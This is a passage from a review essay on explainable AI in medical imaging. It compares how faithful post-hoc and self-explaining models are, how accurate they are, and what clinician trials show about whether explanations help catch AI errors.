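| Aroma, irrelevant word first | 14.8% | 4.2% | 13.0% |
| Aroma, any such misranking | 32.1% | 13.5% | 31.6% |
| Palate, irrelevant word first | 2.9% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Palate, any such misranking | 13.9% | 9.2% | 29.8% |

One review shows the reverse of model B's misleading heatmap. The network's palate rating clearly depended on only one word, "gorgeous". LIME and SHAP ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, although neither word affected the rating, and L2X did not place "gorgeous" among its top 13 words. "Mouthfeel" is such a natural reason for a palate rating that most people would have accepted the explanation and missed that the network relied on an odd word.

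Some apparent errors by LIME and SHAP may arise because these methods measure something other than which evidence the model used. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that scores a review 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains only "good" and 0 if it contains neither. For a review with both words, the model uses "nice" and ignores "good". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would matter if "nice" were missing. These values correctly describe how the model behaves when words are removed, but they would mislead someone who took them as a list of the evidence used.

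This defence doesn't apply to L2X, since its purpose is to select the evidence for one prediction. But its user must set the number of words to select in advance, and Camburu and colleagues based that number on what human readers had highlighted, which may not match the number the network relies on.

The test counts an error only when the researchers can prove one, so a good score doesn't show that an explainer is faithful in general. Camburu and colleagues suggest a version for images. The network would select patches of an image, then predict from a copy in which the other patches are blurred. The same check would then identify patches that had no effect.

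*An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) tests Anchor, a post-hoc method that looks for conditions sufficient to produce a prediction, on a network that converts exactly into a set of rules. In one case, Anchor's rule included features that the network did not contain. Because the network's rules are known, the error is clearly the explainer's. Such a rule may still predict the network's output well if those features correlate with the ones the network uses, but it cannot describe how the network reached its decision.

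### Who answers for an explanation

Asking whose error it is can also mean asking who is responsible for it. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into evidence, the information taken from the model, and interpretation, the meaning people give it. With Grad-CAM, the evidence is feature maps and derivatives, and the interpretation is that the bright areas influenced the prediction most.

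In their account, the model "owns" the evidence and human users own the interpretation. A post-hoc tool adds another owner, because it processes the evidence before anyone sees it. Its developers are responsible for ensuring it represents the model accurately, and users are responsible for critically assessing what it shows.

Separating evidence from interpretation is useful because the evidence can be correct while the interpretation is false. Software may calculate every derivative correctly, yet a bright patch in the resulting saliency map may not mean that the patch mattered. Rizzo and colleagues apply the same distinction to models that other researchers call inherently interpretable. In a linear model, a larger coefficient indicates a larger effect only if the features are on comparable scales. Measuring age in months instead of years divides its coefficient by 12 without changing any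 prediction.

Even when bad evidence comes from the model itself, the model cannot be held responsible for it. In practice, responsibility has to fall on the people who trained the model, approved it or chose to use it. For model A, they should have discovered that it relied on the marker. For model B, the explainer's developers should have discovered that the explainer highlights markers the network does not use.

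Finding out which component failed doesn't settle who was responsible for preventing the failure. A hospital that bought model B from one company and its explainer from another may share responsibility for the explainer's false heatmap if it didn't test the two together. To investigate later, the hospital would need the original film, the version of the network and the explainer's settings, because a different baseline or random sample could produce a different heatmap.

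It is reasonable to hold doctors responsible for interpretation only as far as they can check it. A radiologist can judge whether the haze on a film looks like pneumonia and can report a heatmap that highlights a marker. But they can't tell from the heatmap whether the hospital has model A or model B, and they may not have the time or software to erase the marker and run the network again. If the developers haven't done such tests beforehand, asking the doctor to assess the explanation critically makes the person least able to find the error responsible for finding it.

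A self-explaining network usually comes from one developer, who cannot blame a separate explainer. That developer should also be responsible for whether the concept names are accurate. A radiologist who relies on a score labeled "opacity" trusts that somebody has tested whether the score responds to opacity in the lung, including on films from hospitals that use different markers.

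## Accuracy of self-explaining models on medical images

Rudin and Elton disagree about whether building explanation into a neural network makes it less accurate. The most useful evidence comes from studies that trained self-explaining and black-box networks on the same medical images. Several of these studies also measured whether the explanation marked the diseased tissue, and found that this was a poor predictor of whether the diagnosis was correct.

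### Sparse BagNet and ResNet-50

Djoumessi and colleagues trained the sparse BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of a retinal photograph, to detect diabetic retinopathy from its mildest stage. They trained ResNet-50, a standard black-box network, in the same way. They tested both on 6,956 other photographs from the same collection, of which 1,838 showed the disease. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

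| Measure | Sparse BagNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.906 (0.900–0.913) | 0.914 (0.907–0.921) |
| AUC | 0.904 (0.894–0.913) | 0.935 (0.927–0.943) |
| Sensitivity | 0.709 (0.688–0.729) | 0.765 (0.745–0.784) |
| Specificity | 0.977 (0.973–0.981) | 0.967 (0.962–0.972) |

Djoumessi and colleagues call the BagNet's performance "comparable" to the ResNet-50's. That is fair for accuracy, where the two models' intervals overlap, but the intervals don't overlap for any other measure. The rates imply that the BagNet missed about 535 diseased photographs and raised about 118 false alarms, while the ResNet-50 missed about 432 and raised about 169. The accuracy figures are close partly because the BagNet's 51 fewer false alarms offset about half of its 103 extra misses.

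At a lower threshold, the BagNet would detect more disease but raise more false alarms. The ResNet-50 also has the higher AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. In random pairs of one diseased and one healthy photograph, the BagNet ranked the healthy one as more suspicious 9.6% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the ResNet-50. The BagNet's higher error rate is a real disadvantage for a screening programme.

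The intervals understate the uncertainty in the size of the gap because they account only for the choice of test photographs, and retraining the same architecture can also change the result. Djoumessi and Berens's Soft-CAM study reported an AUC of 0.923 for a ResNet-50 on photographs from the same collection, 0.012 lower than here.

The BagNet had the higher AUC on four of ten datasets from elsewhere, and the ResNet-50 on the other six. The intervals were clearly separate on four of the ten. The ResNet-50 was better on datasets from China (0.963 against 0.926), France (0.925 against 0.876) and Paraguay (0.967 against 0.936), and the BagNet on one from India (0.995 against 0.972). The Chinese dataset is by far the largest. On its 6,248 diseased photographs, the BagNet's sensitivity was 0.669 and the ResNet-50's was 0.800, so the BagNet missed roughly 800 more cases.

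The simple average over the ten datasets is 0.914 for the BagNet and 0.911 for the ResNet-50. The BagNet's largest lead over the ResNet-50 was on a Finnish dataset with only five healthy photographs. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.912 for the BagNet and 0.922 for the ResNet-50.

### Chest X-rays in patches

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version of the same idea on chest X-rays in *MedicalPatchNet*. Their model cuts each X-ray into 64 separate squares, classifies each square on its own and averages the scores. The black-box comparison applies the same network, EfficientNetV2-S, to the whole X-ray, so the two differ only in whether information can pass between squares.

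Over ten findings, the average AUC was 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the black box. Over all 14 findings in the dataset, the averages were 0.902 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.911 for the black box. Their averages on the four remaining labels, which include pneumonia, were therefore about 0.89 and 0.92. Wienholt and colleagues name pneumonia as the exception to the models' similar performance, and larger squares gave noticeably better results for it. MedicalPatchNet also had lower average sensitivity over the 14 findings, at 0.763 compared with 0.798 for the black box.

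The loss of accuracy was close to zero for most findings and concentrated in a few. The average would be a poor guide for a hospital that wanted the network mainly for pneumonia.

### When a design suits a disease

Every self-explaining design includes an assumption about what the disease looks like. A BagNet relies on a small patch being enough to recognise a sign of disease. Early diabetic retinopathy fits this assumption well, because it causes tiny separate lesions such as microaneurysms (bulges in small blood vessels). Djoumessi and colleagues attribute their results to this fit, which is weaker for the larger lesions of advanced disease.

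A model that averages patches also can't interpret one sign in light of another. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, which often involves both an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in both lungs. Both signs add to the model's total, but a cloudy patch adds the same amount whether or not the heart is enlarged. A radiologist might suspect fluid if the heart is enlarged and infection if it isn't.

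It is sometimes hard to predict which findings need the wider view. For example, MedicalPatchNet matched the black box on enlarged hearts, even though none of its squares is large enough to compare the heart's width with the chest's. It probably relies on local cues, such as the shape of the heart's edge. These were good enough for this dataset, but a radiologist would measure the two widths.

Prototype networks are instead based on the assumption that a disease consists of patterns that recur from patient to patient. *Exploring Prototype Networks for Surgical Vision* reports that they performed worse than conventional networks at outlining structures in surgical images. It suggests this is partly because organs are continuous, change shape during an operation and look different from each angle, so they don't divide neatly into stable parts. When Wienholt and colleagues trained two prototype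 networks on their chest X-rays, ProtoPNet performed close to chance and PIP-Net learned only a few of the 14 labels. The researchers used the original developers' default settings, so more tuning might have helped.

### Marking the right place

The BagNet located lesions much better than a heatmap made by applying Guided Backpropagation to the ResNet-50. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 photographs, and Djoumessi and colleagues calculated the share of each method's highlighted regions that contained a lesion. This share was 0.941 for the BagNet (they also report it as 0.960) and 0.656 for Guided Backpropagation. On five outside datasets, it ranged from 0.656 to 0.965 for the BagNet and from 0 to 0.336 for Guided Backpropagation.

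Guided Backpropagation may have caused the ResNet-50's low score, even if the network was using the right parts of the image. The ResNet-50 diagnosed the disease better than the BagNet on the main test, and Guided Backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. The BagNet avoids this uncertainty because each score can depend only on the patch it belongs to.

MedicalPatchNet's advantage over heatmaps is less clear. Its most highlighted point fell inside the radiologists' outline of the abnormality 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM and 81.4% for a radiologist. But the 48.5% comes from the raw patch scores, which beat Grad-CAM by large margins on four of the ten findings and did not beat it on the other six. Two of the four, collapsed lung and lung lesions, have very wide confidence intervals. A version that weights the scores by the predicted probability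 averaged 47.1% and beat Grad-CAM on nine findings. When Wienholt and colleagues measured the overlap of whole areas in correctly detected cases, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) did better than both versions of MedicalPatchNet.

A faithful map should sometimes miss the disease, because a network sometimes relies on something else in the image. In one X-ray that the networks wrongly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, MedicalPatchNet and all three heatmap methods highlighted a chest tube. Doctors use such tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so a network can use the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The maps would have scored badly on locating the disease, but they explained the mistake.

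### Looking at the lesion and getting it wrong

IAIA-BL, the prototype network for mammograms, shows the opposite problem. It first classifies the margin of a breast mass as circumscribed (smooth and well defined), indistinct or spiculated by comparing the mass with others from its training data. It then uses the margin scores to estimate whether the mass is cancerous. Its training data came from Duke University. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, tested it on two sets of images from elsewhere, one from Emory University and one from iCAD, a company that makes cancer detection software. They measured activation precision, the share of the strongly highlighted area that lies inside the box a radiologist drew around the mass.

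| Measure | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin AUC, IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Margin AUC, VGG-16 (black box) | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Activation precision, IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Activation precision, VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

IAIA-BL's explanations marked the mass almost perfectly at every site, but its classification of margins was much less accurate at the new sites. For indistinct margins at Emory, the AUC was 0.50, so a radiologist there would have seen the correct area highlighted alongside a label no better than a guess.

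The two results are compatible because location is only part of IAIA-BL's explanation. The highlighted area shows which tissue the network compared with its prototypes. The network then uses a hidden measure of similarity to judge whether the margin resembles the prototype. A radiologist could compare the two images and disagree with that judgment, but a correct location gives no reason to expect that the network's comparison is sound.

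IAIA-BL's activation precision also resulted partly from its training. Radiologists had outlined the relevant part of the mass in 15 of the 516 training images, and the loss penalised activation outside the outlines. IAIA-BL learned to keep its activation mostly within the relevant area, and it also did so on images from new hospitals. ProtoPNet, which had no such penalty, scored only 0.55 to 0.77. IAIA-BL's perfect score at Emory may be partly because the radiologists there seem to have drawn looser boxes.

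Moffett and colleagues conclude that confusion by background tissue cannot explain the drop in performance. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because IAIA-BL uses the same kind of image network as ProtoPNet, in which a highlighted cell can depend on pixels well outside it. Differences between scanners also affect how the lesion itself looks. About 80% of the Duke test images came from General Electric machines, while all the Emory images came from Hologic ones.

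Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements between radiologists, who often differ about margins. A single radiologist labelled all the margins at Duke, for both training and testing, whereas several labelled them at the other sites. The results for cancer are more reliable because biopsies determined whether a mass was cancerous. IAIA-BL's AUC for cancer fell from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory, and the black box's fell from 0.88 to 0.80, though the intervals overlap.

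The difference at Emory was larger in practice than in these figures. With thresholds chosen on the Duke data, both networks flagged 26 of the 27 images that showed cancer, but IAIA-BL flagged 65 of the 76 images of benign masses and the black box flagged 43.

Conversely, a model can answer correctly while its explanation is badly placed. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) adapted large pretrained image networks to retinal photographs and reached an AUC of up to 0.920 on an outside dataset. They then applied two heatmap methods to 49 diseased photographs that one of the networks had classified correctly. The brightest point fell on a lesion in only 12% of them with Grad-CAM and 16% with HiResCAM. The heatmaps had just 16 × 16 cells and many of the lesions are tiny, so the poor placement may reflect the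 explainers more than the network.

### Large pretrained networks

Many developers now start from a large network that has already learned general visual features from enormous numbers of images. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) trains a self-explaining classifier on top of one such network, DINOv3, which is left unchanged. The classifier learns 144 unnamed concepts, each of which adds evidence for each diagnosis. It then groups the concepts into four to six scales, each contrasting one group of diagnoses with another. The contributions still add up to exactly the same scores, so the grouping itself does not reduce accuracy.

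The table compares DDxBasis with the best published results and with two other classifiers built on the same DINOv3 network. These are PIP-Net and an attentive probe, a small black-box classifier that reads DINOv3's last layer. The chest X-ray figures are AUCs multiplied by 100. The others are balanced accuracies, which give rare diagnoses the same weight as common ones.

| Task | Attentive probe | PIP-Net | DDxBasis | Best published |
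|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 76.4 | 69.6 | 86.1 | 85.3–87.5 |
| Blood cells | 98.3 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 98.9–99.0 |
| Bone marrow cells | 70.1 | 66.5 | 80.6 | 71.4–75.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 79.2 | 75.2 | 81.3 | 82.3–84.4 |

PIP-Net did worse than the black-box probe on all four tasks, as critics of built-in explanation would expect, but DDxBasis did better on all of them. Much of DDxBasis's lead comes from using all 12 layers of DINOv3, but not all of it, since black-box classifiers that merged the layers' features did much worse. Comparisons with published results are less exact because each study had its own protocol. Specialised models lead by 1.0 to 3.1 points on chest X-rays, but some of them had trained on X-rays or used sharper images.

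One part of Huang and colleagues' design directly tested whether a more readable model has to be less accurate. It gives each concept a gate, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the concept is present. On skin lesions, the gates lowered the accuracy of individual layers by 1.4 points on average but raised the combined model's accuracy from 84.3% to 86.1%, because the layers then had fewer mistakes in common.

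The explanations also suggested that some of the accuracy on chest X-rays came from a shortcut. One scale tracked whether the film came from a standard X-ray room or from a portable machine at the bedside, where patients tend to be sicker. The AUC was 0.88 when the diagnosis was the one usually seen with that type of film and 0.66 when it wasn't. Removing such a shortcut can make a model more accurate. Huang and colleagues added a green dot to most melanoma images in the training set, then to images of other lesions instead in the test set. Deleting the scale that had picked up the dot raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0%.

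Other work with pretrained networks suggests the same, with some reservations. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) turns the features of a network for images of the digestive tract into short if-then rules and reports no significant loss of accuracy. But the features used in such rules may be hard to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested how well people could understand the features in large pretrained networks, and found them less interpretable than those of conventionally trained networks of the same size. A network's performance was a poor predictor of its interpretability. DINOv3 was among the most capable networks and also among the most interpretable of the pretrained ones.

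### Is there a trade-off?

The argument for a trade-off between self-explanation and accuracy is that a constraint can only shrink the set of functions a network can learn, so accuracy falls if the best function is excluded. The BagNet's lower AUC and the weak results of MedicalPatchNet on pneumonia and of PIP-Net are consistent with this argument.

The opposing argument is that a constraint can also prevent a network from learning accidents of its training data. Yang and colleagues support it with a bound for SMILE, the select-then-predict network for several kinds of patient data. The gap between error on training cases and error on new ones grows roughly no faster than

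√((I + 1)/N)

where I is the information that the selected parts retain about the full input and N is the number of training cases. Selecting less information therefore tightens the bound. This shows that the network should do about as well on new patients as in training, but not that it does well in training. A selector that kept nothing would have the smallest bound and could not diagnose anyone.

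Yang and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the bound. When they added SMILE's selection step to two existing networks for grading glaucoma, agreement with the correct grades rose from 65.4% to 69.2% in one and from 70.1% to 72.4% in the other. The dataset covered only 100 patients, and preventing overfitting helps most when data are scarce. On brain scans from 1,604 people with and without depression, SMILE had the best accuracy of five models but a lower AUC than two of them (73.5% against 77.7% and 82.2%).

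A third group of results shows no loss of accuracy because the constraint changes almost nothing. In *TTE-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) swap the last two steps of a trained ResNet-50, as in the sparse BagNet. This leaves every prediction unchanged, so accuracy stays at 0.899 for retinal photographs and 0.953 for pneumonia X-rays. They call the resulting network self-explainable because it now computes its prediction from a visible map, but they report that this map is identical to the one the post-hoc method CAM produces. On the X-rays, only 12% of the activation fell inside the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the pneumonia.

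Soft-CAM makes the same change before training, with similar results. The self-explaining VGG-16 had a higher AUC than the black box on retinal photographs (0.942 against 0.938), while the self-explaining ResNet-50 had a lower AUC on chest X-rays (0.983 against 0.988). Neither method stops a region's score from depending on distant parts of the image. The BagNet does, which makes its map more informative but also means it can lose more accuracy.

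How much accuracy a self-explaining model loses, if any, depends on how much its design actually restricts the network and on whether the restriction suits the disease. Rudin is right that accuracy doesn't always suffer, since some restricted models match or beat their black-box counterparts. Elton's doubts are still reasonable for any particular hospital, because nobody can tell in advance whether a given design will suit a given disease. If one design fails, another interpretable model may still be accurate for the task.

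The evidence on either side is still thin. In the review by Fotopoulos and colleagues, only nine of 371 studies of cancer imaging made a deep network interpretable by constraining its structure. Moffett and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 90 mammography models in which IAIA-BL was the only inherently interpretable one. Developers also run most of the comparisons themselves and choose the black box. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and the BagNet might have trailed a newer network by more. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) found that for most tasks, with the exception of grading diabetic retinopathy, compact general-purpose networks were nearly as good as a much larger one pretrained on retinal images.

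## Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

At Emory, IAIA-BL highlighted the right tissue in mammograms even when its label for the margin was no better than chance. To learn whether a radiologist would notice the bad label or be reassured by the well-placed highlight, researchers have to have clinicians use the model and count their mistakes, because measurements of the network can't show this.

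### What a trial has to separate

A trial needs at least three conditions to measure whether explanations help. Clinicians diagnose some cases alone, some with the AI's prediction, and some with both the prediction and an explanation. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the prediction, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding the explanation. Without the prediction-only condition, researchers would attribute the prediction's effect to the explanation.

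Researchers also have to separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, because an explanation may simply make clinicians agree with the AI more often. That would reduce underreliance (rejecting correct predictions) but increase overreliance (accepting wrong ones). *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) extends these terms to numerical estimates. Overreliance then means following the model when its estimate is worse than the clinician's own, and underreliance means ignoring it when its estimate is better.

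The trials below used stored images, recordings or written cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

### Boxes on retinal photographs

Djoumessi and colleagues used the sparse BagNet in a trial with all three conditions. Six ophthalmologists judged whether retinal photographs showed diabetic retinopathy. In each condition they saw 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the BagNet classified 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly. The table shows the share of correct answers.

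| Photographs | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.611 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Healthy | 0.567 | 0.842 | 0.817 |
| Mild disease | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.733 |

Seeing the network's prediction improved the ophthalmologists' accuracy by 14.7 points. Adding boxes around suspicious patches improved it by another 2.8, which was not statistically significant. Djoumessi and colleagues emphasise mild disease, where the ophthalmologists did significantly better than alone only when they had the boxes. But the difference between having the prediction alone (0.617) and having the boxes as well (0.733) was not significant either (p = 0.13). The result is promising for a network designed to find small lesions, but it needs to be tested in a larger trial.

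The clearest benefit was speed. The ophthalmologists took an average of 15.2 seconds per decision alone, 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with the boxes. Practice might explain part of this, since the paper does not mention randomising the order of the tasks. However, if the ophthalmologists had been getting steadily faster, their times would also have fallen between the first task and the second, and they did not.

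When the BagNet was wrong, neither the prediction nor the boxes had a detectable effect on accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the model's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions, but the study was too small to support this. Six people judged 15 photographs, which gives only 90 decisions per condition. A trial would need about 385 decisions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50%, even if every decision were independent. When the model was wrong, the ophthalmologists also decided faster with the boxes than with the prediction alone, although these photographs needed more scrutiny.

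The paper reports that the boxes improved accuracy over the prediction alone for photographs the model got right (p < 0.0001). This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, in which the boxes produced only about 10 more correct answers out of 360. Three of the six ophthalmologists were also co-authors, who knew what the boxes were meant to do but not the correct labels.

### Prototypes for brain recordings and pregnancy scans

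Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), with Rudin as one of the senior authors, tested a prototype network on EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity, in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*. The network classifies recordings from intensive care patients as seizures, one of four other potentially harmful patterns, or other. It explains its answer by showing stored recordings that resemble the new one.

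Eight people took part, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG specialists. Each classified the same 100 recordings with and without the network, two weeks apart. Average accuracy rose from 47% without the network to 71% with it, and all eight improved. Decisions took 32 seconds with the network and 25 without it.

This is a large improvement, but the study had no prediction-only condition. Users saw a bar chart of the network's predictions next to a stored recording, and the chart alone might have produced most of the gain. In the retinal study, the prediction accounted for 14.7 of the 17.5 points ophthalmologists gained. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the network may help less with ambiguous ones.

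Nicolson and colleagues measured the effects of the prediction and the explanation separately. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a prototype network's estimate, and finally with its explanation too. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had simply used its estimates.

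To measure how far the network moved each clinician, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (network's estimate − first estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 200 days, the network predicts 220 and the clinician settles on 213, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant change. The share of estimates on which clinicians relied on the network appropriately rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was also not significant.

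Individual clinicians reacted very differently to the explanations, which the averages do not show. One clinician agreed with the network on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved, but a hospital could learn who found them helpful only after the clinicians had used the system. Confidence rose slightly with explanations, although accuracy did not clearly improve.

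These clinicians do not normally estimate the length of a pregnancy by eye, which may have made them more willing to accept advice. They might rely on the network less for a familiar task.

### Letting clinicians correct the concepts

The corrections in Koh and colleagues' knee experiment came from a dataset, not from clinicians. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who could change its concept scores with sliders. Each participant classified ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model classified seven of the ten correctly.

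Seven participants used the sliders to change the model's concept scores, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered its diagnosis. Those who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. The changes often made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues infer that the model weighs the concepts differently than clinicians do.

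Furby and colleagues are more optimistic about trust, suggesting that the sliders helped participants trust the model to the right degree. The model was 70% accurate, and participants agreed with its original diagnosis on 65.6% of the photographs where they changed a score, compared with 81.8% of the others. But agreeing with a model 70% of the time helps only if those are the cases it got right, and the participants who used the sliders were hardly more accurate. They may also have used the sliders mostly on photographs where they already disagreed with the model.

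### Heatmaps for radiologists

The study most often cited in favour of post-hoc explanation is a randomised experiment with 113 US radiologists. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked them to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. All the radiologists worked with AI. Half received an AI score for each X-ray, and the others received the same score with a heatmap.

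Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. The 4.7-point gain was significant and required no extra time. It came entirely from fewer false alarms, because both groups found 90.4% of the lesions.

The published rates imply that the AI read 45 of the X-rays correctly and five incorrectly. These figures make it possible to calculate the average number of mistakes per radiologist.

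| Mistake | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct prediction (45 X-rays) | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Accepted a wrong prediction (5 X-rays) | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 14.5 | 10.5 |

The heatmaps reduced underreliance a good deal, but there was no evidence that they helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without, though the difference may be due to chance because the AI was wrong on only five X-rays.

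Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as evidence that heatmaps make experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions. Senoner and colleagues make this claim in their discussion, where they combine the radiologists' results with those of 48 factory workers who inspected circuit boards in a parallel experiment. The claim was true of the factory workers, who overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4% without. The two groups may differ because a worker can see whether a component is missing at a highlighted spot, but a radiologist may still not know what a highlighted shadow is.

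The table also shows that the radiologists would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every prediction, since the AI made only five. But the AI's five mistakes included missing two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average. They were cautious, raising many false alarms but finding more disease, which may be a reasonable choice.

### A heatmap that shows the flaw

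The wrong predictions in that experiment were ordinary mistakes. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested systematic errors, which are more dangerous. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also received heatmap explanations with the predictions.

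| AI model | Change without explanations (points) | Change with explanations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. Explanations recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model, and this effect was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but the explanations are unlikely to have prevented most of the loss.

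According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps explicitly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Unfaithful heatmaps are therefore not an obvious reason for the clinicians' failure to catch the errors. But the models' flaw was harder to recognise than the snow that made Ribeiro and colleagues' students distrust a classifier. A faithful explanation makes it possible to catch such an error, but a clinician who sees a highlighted patch of bone on one patient's X-ray still has to recognise that it is irrelevant, conclude that the model is flawed and discard a prediction that may look sensible.

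### Written explanations

Written explanations are easier to read than heatmaps, and this can make a wrong prediction harder to reject. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI's finding on each of 80 chest X-rays. Participants saw 20 findings without an explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct.

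Across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The worst combination was a wrong finding with a mostly correct written explanation, where participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and supported this with a description that the radiologists had rated highly.

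The same persuasiveness helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Participants with written explanations were then 6.6 points more accurate than those with heatmaps, because poor text was less likely than a poor heatmap to make them doubt the AI's finding. Explanations generally helped when good ones accompanied correct findings and poor ones accompanied wrong findings. In those cases, showing both text and heatmap improved accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Developers can't ensure this match, because in practice nobody knows at the time which findings are wrong. Kayser and colleagues selected X-rays to cover the full range of explanation quality, so the trial does not show how often each combination would occur in a hospital.

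Participants liked the written explanations best. They estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same image classifier. A hospital that chose the system its clinicians preferred would therefore have chosen the one that led them to accept more errors.

### Why these trials cannot rank the two approaches

No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have compared clinicians' decisions when they were given built-in versus post-hoc explanations of equally accurate models. Three studies come close.

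The trial by Kayser and colleagues compares written explanations with heatmaps more than it compares built-in with post-hoc explanations. They describe the written explanations as self-explaining and the heatmaps as post-hoc, but the network generated each text after predicting the finding.

Furby and colleagues gave half of their participants saliency maps in addition to the concept scores. This group was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the other group (p = 0.09). The two kinds of explanation may work well together, but the result is very uncertain because the study had only six people in each group and ten photographs. No group saw saliency maps without concept scores.

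*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that highlighted image features than with explanations based on prototypes. The study compared formats, and a self-explaining network and a black box can present explanations in the same format. For example, a developer can show similar past cases next to a black box's prediction, and the display would look like a prototype network's even though the cases had no role in the computation.

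Comparing results from different trials does not supply the missing evidence. Barnett and colleagues' gain of 24 points looks much larger than Senoner and colleagues' 4.7, but it includes the value of the prediction. The nearest equivalent for the BagNet is 2.8 points, measured on a different disease with six ophthalmologists. Most trials don't isolate the effect of the explanation. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 87 studies that compared people working alone with people using AI, and 76 of them reported positive results. It found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

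Even trials with identical conditions can disagree because they include different numbers of AI errors. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the overall effect of an explanation is

effect = p · (effect when the AI is right) + (1 − p) · (effect when it is wrong)

Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 6 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, as in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, the explanation would appear to raise accuracy by 4.4 points overall. If the AI is right 70% of the time, as in Kayser and colleagues' study, the gain would be 1.2 points. At 50%, the same explanation would appear to lower accuracy by 2 points.

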